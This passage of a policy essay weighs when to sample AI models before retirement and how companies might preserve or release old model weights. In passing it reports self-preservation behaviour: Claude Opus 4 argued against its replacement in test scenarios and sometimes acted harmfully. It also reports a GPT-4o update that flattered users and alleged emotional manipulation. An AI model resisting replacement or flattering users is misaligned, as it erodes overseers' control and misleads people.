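| 50% | $450 | $247.50 |
| 90% | $450 | $445.50 |
| 99% | $450 | $490.05 |

Someone who samples a model unnecessarily loses at most $45, while someone who waits to sample a model that then disappears loses outputs worth $450 after costs.

The rule of Milička and colleagues follows when *q* is close to 0 or 1. If *q* is close to 0, as they assume for closed models, sampling now is better whenever the outputs are worth more than they cost. If *q* is close to 1, as it may be for an open-weight model with a stored copy, waiting is better whenever generating the outputs will be cheaper later.

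Many cases fall in between because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company keeps a closed model's weights, a 50% chance that it then lets researchers use them, and a 90% chance that the software can be made to work. Multiplying these invented probabilities gives a *q* of about 0.41, well below the threshold in the example. A researcher with a private copy of an open-weight model doesn't need a company's permission, but still needs working software and suitable hardware.

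The threshold also depends on the value of the outputs. With the same costs, waiting is justified if *q* is above 0.18 for outputs worth $60, and above 0.99 for outputs worth $5,000. So it is more reasonable to risk waiting with an obscure model than with one that millions of people used.

Labour costs can make either sampling now or waiting the better choice. If both options need an extra $400 of work, the threshold in the $500 example falls from 0.91 to 0.53, because someone who waits avoids paying for the work if the model is lost. But reviving an old model may take more work than sending requests to a service that is already running. If this makes sampling later cost more than sampling now, sampling now is better even if the model is certain to survive.

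For a small collection from an open-weight model, sampling now could easily cost less than waiting. The tokens may cost less than a dollar today, while a researcher in twenty years might spend days getting the software to work. The case for waiting is stronger for very large collections, where computing costs more than labour, and for the many models that researchers may never want to study.

### Later questions and dated outputs

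The formula assumes that the collector already knows what to ask, so it omits the value of new questions that could be asked later if the weights are preserved. That value is a good reason to preserve the weights, but not to skip sampling, because sampling a model does not use up its weights.

The formula also treats outputs generated later as equal to those from the original service. Outputs from 2026 have an extra value as evidence of what the service returned then, with the system prompt and filters of the time. They can also show whether a revived model behaves as it used to. If this extra value is *d*, sampling now is better when

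(1 − *q*)*v* + *d* > *c₀* − *qc₁*.

In the example, waiting saves $45 if the model is certain to survive, so a *d* above $45 is enough to justify sampling now. This helps explain the exceptions that Milička and colleagues made. They sampled DeepSeek-V3 on December 27, 2024, in the month of its release, under the name deepseek-chat, which does not specify a version. Their texts record what that name returned that day, which the stored weights alone could not show.

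For important open-weight models, it is usually best to collect a small sample now and the rest later if someone needs it. At SemiAnalysis's H100 price, collecting 20 replies to each of 50 prompts from Llama 3.3 70B would cost about 46 cents in computing. A collector with a limited budget should spend most of it on closed models, starting with those that have a shutdown date, and should not hold much back for questions that someone might think of after a model is retired.

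## Will companies keep old weights and let others use them?

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. OpenAI has made no such general promise, although its chief executive said in 2025 that it would keep GPT-4's weights. Neither company has promised to let outsiders run all its old models later, so regenerating outputs from them will depend on whether the company decides to allow it.

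### Anthropic's commitment

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic announced a commitment to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and those it uses significantly for its own work. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step, which seems fair, since storing a model the size of GPT-3 costs only a few dollars a year. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, assumed the company had already been keeping the weights, but thought the commitment went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

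Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes took harmful actions when a scenario left it no other options. Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will make such behaviour less likely. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

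People can support keeping the weights without accepting the fourth reason. Mowshowitz quotes Willison, who can't take the welfare argument seriously but is entirely in favour of archiving weights. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks the welfare question deserves some precaution but rejects the safety argument. In his view, if a company has to choose its policies to avoid provoking a dangerous model, it should never have built and released that model. This is a serious criticism, but it leaves open what the company should do with a model that already exists.

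Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them and stores the transcripts with the weights. It ran a pilot with the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, popularly called Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. The company records such preferences but does not commit to acting on them.

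Some users Mowshowitz quoted distrusted the neutral answers because they thought models were more reserved with Anthropic's staff. One suggested outside interviewers. Mowshowitz saw no reason to treat the users' conversations as more genuine, but he liked the idea of collecting both. For a historian, the interviews show how a model answered one kind of question in one setting, so they can't replace a broad sample of its ordinary replies.

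### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, after the first full retirement process under the new commitments. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published in February, announced that all paying users of claude.ai could keep using the model. Others could apply for API access, which Anthropic said it would grant liberally.

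In its retirement interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. The essays are a small example of new text from a retired model.

Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting, but did not commit to doing the same for other models. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 20 retired model versions. It had retired seven of them after Opus 3 and does not appear to have announced a similar exception for any of those seven. The company still hopes to make past models public again but has given no date.

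### OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in spring 2025, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would keep its weights on "a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future". TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes the post in full. Altman did not say which historians would receive the weights, when they would receive them, or which of the GPT-4 snapshots he meant.

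This is OpenAI's clearest public statement about old weights, and it concerns one model. On its deprecations page, OpenAI describes notice periods and replacement models in detail but does not promise to preserve weights. It offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown only "in some cases", and developers have to ask the sales team about it, so the offer is of little use to a historian without a large budget.

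According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, the company also lets some organisations keep using older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition period, so that they can finish projects and adapt their work to newer models. A university could collect outputs during that period, but could not rely on it for a long study.

In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to weights when it deprecates a model, and to document each major model's behaviour and known limitations before retiring it. Publishing such a policy would be useful even if OpenAI deletes some weights, because researchers would then know which models they had to sample before the shutdown.

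Google does not appear to have publicly committed to keeping the weights of retired PaLM or Gemini models. It publishes the weights of its Gemma models, but nobody can use those to run an old version of Gemini.

### What the promises leave open

These statements are voluntary. A social media post or company announcement may not be a contract that a researcher could enforce, and later managers could change their minds.

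Anthropic's November commitment is also limited to the lifetime of the company. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed and hold them until they were safe to release. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have, repeats the pledge, as The Decoder reported. It adds that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even after the company ends, but allows for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. This is an improvement, but the constitution doesn't name a successor or set aside money for one.

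The limit may matter sooner if Anthropic's ownership changes. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting its planned share offering to investors on November 10, 2026. Selling shares to the public does not end the company or its promise, but a later merger or sale could lead to a dispute over whether the "lifetime of Anthropic as a company" had ended.

It is also unclear how many versions each promise covers. Anthropic's commitment does not mention the intermediate copies that developers save during training, which researchers need for some studies of how a behaviour arose. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's models without giving each version a public name. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days. Historians would probably want that version more than most, but OpenAI could delete it and still truthfully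 say it had kept GPT-4o.

In their statements, both companies discuss weights but do not mention the tokenizer, system prompt or software that a usable archive also needs. A company can probably still find these a year after retiring a model, but it may be much less likely to find them after twenty years of staff changes.

Outsiders also have no way to check that the weights still exist. The company could allow an auditor to run a simple test:

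1. On the day of retirement, the auditor visits the company and chooses 50 long random numbers.
2. The auditor combines each number with the file of weights, calculates a checksum and takes away only the numbers and checksums.
3. Each year, the auditor sends the company one unused number and asks for the matching checksum.
4. A correct reply shows that the company still has the complete file, because it could not have calculated the checksum without it.

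The auditor never needs a copy of the weights. The test would not show that the company can still run the model, so the auditor should also occasionally ask the company to rerun some old prompts.

### The campaign for GPT-4o's weights

Users of GPT-4o have put the most public pressure on a company to preserve an old model. When OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, existing conversations switched automatically to the closest GPT-5 model (Willison, 2025). OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, this was the only clear success of the users' campaign.

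The campaigners have asked for less over time. A petition started in April 2025 to keep GPT-4o available as an ordinary choice had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. After OpenAI announced the model's final removal from ChatGPT, *Save GPT-4o* asked the company to publish the weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. That petition had only 472 signatures in October. Perhaps most supporters wanted to talk to the model and couldn't run it themselves.

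The petition also disputed OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 for months, and free users could not select GPT-4o. These are good reasons not to treat 0.1% as a measure of how many people preferred the model, but they do not show that it would have been cheap to keep.

On February 28, 2026, about thirty people held a vigil for GPT-4o outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Campaigners in the #keep4o group have collected more than 1,070 testimonials about the model in what they call a permanent archive. The testimonials are useful evidence of what GPT-4o meant to its most devoted users, but not of how it answered people in general.

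In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence. If OpenAI had not yet decided, the coalition asked it to at least promise publicly not to delete the weights.

On October 7, a user called BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release, in which OpenAI would publish the finished model but keep its training data, training methods and internal tools secret. BlueBeba compared this to sharing a dish without the recipe, and complained that OpenAI was retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as too valuable to ever release. 量子位 reported on October 11 that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last GPT-4o snapshots in January.

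### Four ways to keep an old model

The choice is wider than between a locked drive and a public download.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private storage | The company | Most retired Claude models |
| Access on request | People the company approves | Claude Opus 3 |
| Deposit with a trusted body | People the library, museum or institute approves | None known for a major closed language model |
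| Public release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 |

**Private storage** keeps the other three arrangements possible. It does nothing for researchers until the company chooses one of them.

Access on request would satisfy many researchers. The company can run the model with software it already knows and does not have to hand over the weights. Anthropic does this with Opus 3, and OpenAI temporarily did something similar with code-davinci-002 in 2023. But the company decides who gets access, so it could turn away a critic, and the access ends if the company loses interest or closes.

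**Deposit** would mean giving a copy of the weights to someone outside the company. A library could keep them sealed until an agreed date or until the company closed. Archives often seal private letters until a set date. Business customers sometimes use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a neutral firm holds a supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. The closest example in AI is the release of AlexNet's source code through the Computer History Museum.

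Storage would cost the library little. At $1 per terabyte per month, three copies of a one-terabyte model would cost $36 a year. The library would spend far more on security and on staff who could run the model when someone had permission to use it.

**Public release** is the only one of the four that lets people examine the model without asking anyone. Elon Musk's company xAI is the best example of a developer publishing its older commercial models. It released Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2024, and the petition *Open Source GPT-4o* cites this release to argue that OpenAI could do the same. However, xAI published the base model, not the chatbot that people had used.

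In August 2025, xAI published the weights of its best model of 2024, which reports call either Grok 2 or Grok 2.5. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* says running them requires eight GPUs with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. Eight 40-gigabyte GPUs have 320 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fit only if the software stores them at lower precision, which can change some of the output. Few historians have this equipment, but a university could rent it.

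Grok 2's licence is more restrictive than Grok-1's. Research and non-commercial use are free, but users may not train other large AI models with it, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Anyone who redistributes the model must credit xAI.

Musk also said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026, but no release appears to have happened by early December. The delay is a reason to be cautious about other informal promises from chief executives, including Altman's about GPT-4.

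### Could an old model still be dangerous?

A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Users can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company cannot fix their copies. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 only a year after its release, so a rule that made every retired model public would sometimes release recent, capable models.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from a coalition of companies dated July 24, defends publishing weights in general. AskFuzz's *Microsoft Nvidia urge US support for open AI models* reports that the coalition conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions may be hard to trace. The coalition argued that people who defend computer systems need models comparable to those available to attackers. Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its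 own Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that, three days after the letter, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed it.

The coalition's reply is less relevant to retired models, since a defender would normally want the newest one available. A better argument for releasing them is that criminals would prefer newer models too. If people can already download a model that is better at every dangerous task, publishing an older one adds little risk. Releasing GPT-3 is therefore much easier to justify than releasing Claude Opus 4.1.

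The GPT-4o coalition relied on OpenAI's August 2024 safety assessment, which rated the model as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But OpenAI published that assessment seven months before it released the version the coalition wants. The assessment also rated the model's ability to persuade people as a medium risk, which is relevant because some users became deeply attached to the model.

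Häggström argues that even private storage can be reckless. He imagines a company discovering, some time after release, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. The company would need to shut the model down quickly, but if it kept the weights, a thief could steal them or an AI system could copy them to another computer. He thinks that in such a case Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights and delete the model. Because he finds the case plausible, he thinks the company should not have made the promise.

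This is a strong argument for an exception, but not for abandoning preservation. It hardly applies to models that others have long surpassed in ability. A reader commenting on Häggström's essay suggests keeping the dangerous weights offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study what had gone wrong, and setting a date for permanent deletion. That would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it. Anthropic's allowance for "extreme cases" might cover Häggström's example, but the company would do better to say so in advance and name who would decide.

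### Trade secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Weights can also help competitors. A rival could inspect the model's design, study its internal calculations, train it further or generate unlimited text for training another model. The company's newer products may still use some of the same methods. For this reason, Mowshowitz thinks it is unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish its retired models. Janus, a commentator he quotes, agrees that Anthropic has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets but suggests letting a trusted third party run the models.

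BlueBeba's distinction between a dish and its recipe partly answers the objection, because a competitor could not read OpenAI's training data or methods directly from the weights. The competitor would still learn much more from the weights than it could through an API. A ban like xAI's on training other models may deter established companies, but xAI would have trouble detecting violations by someone using the files privately. Waiting before releasing the weights is more effective, since a five-year-old design has fewer secrets still worth copying.

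Lawsuits give companies another reason to avoid publishing old models. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and in November seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, according to 量子位. If OpenAI released the weights and the model then harmed someone, OpenAI could face new claims without being able to change or stop the model. Authors could also prompt the model as many times as they wanted to look for passages from their books.

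The same lawsuits that may be a good reason not to publish a model's weights are also a reason to keep them privately rather than destroy them. Courts generally expect the parties to a case to preserve relevant evidence, and the original model could help show how it responded to a vulnerable user.

Staff time is a stronger objection to keeping a model available than to storing its weights. Mowshowitz notes that, besides paying for the computers, a company needs engineers to keep an old model compatible with systems that change around it. He accepts that providing the old speed and reliability would be expensive, but thinks companies should still offer their major old models, if necessary at a higher price and with worse performance.

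A company could save most of the hardware cost by running each model for only one week a year. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, renting the GPUs for a week would cost about $7,900, compared with $413,000 for a whole year. Researchers could submit their prompts in advance, and the company could run them in large batches. This would suit a historian with 10,000 prompts, but not a user who wants to talk to GPT-4o every evening.

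The table shows how far each arrangement answers the main objections, and whether the model would survive the company.

| Concern | Private storage | Access on request | Deposit | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that nobody can reverse | Avoided unless someone steals the weights | Limited by checks on users | Limited if users cannot copy the weights | Not answered, but smaller for old models |
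| Help to competitors | Avoided | Limited | Depends on the terms and security | Not answered, but smaller with age |
| New legal claims | Few | Some | Shared or unclear | Most |
| Company staff time | Very little | Most | Some at the start | Some at the start |
| The company closes | Not answered | Not answered | Answered | Answered if others keep copies |

Companies rarely deposit old weights with an outside institution, but doing so would address several of these concerns. A company could give a museum a sealed copy when it retires a model, let researchers prompt the model after a few years, and publish the weights once stronger open models have made it unremarkable. The company would have to choose an institution that could protect the weights from theft, and agree in advance on who decides when the conditions for release have been met.

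GPT-3 would be a good model to start with, if its weights still exist. Its design is more than six years old, and people can already download far more capable models. OpenAI would still have to consider its licence to Microsoft and possible copyright claims, but these would be easier to handle with a museum than with a public release.
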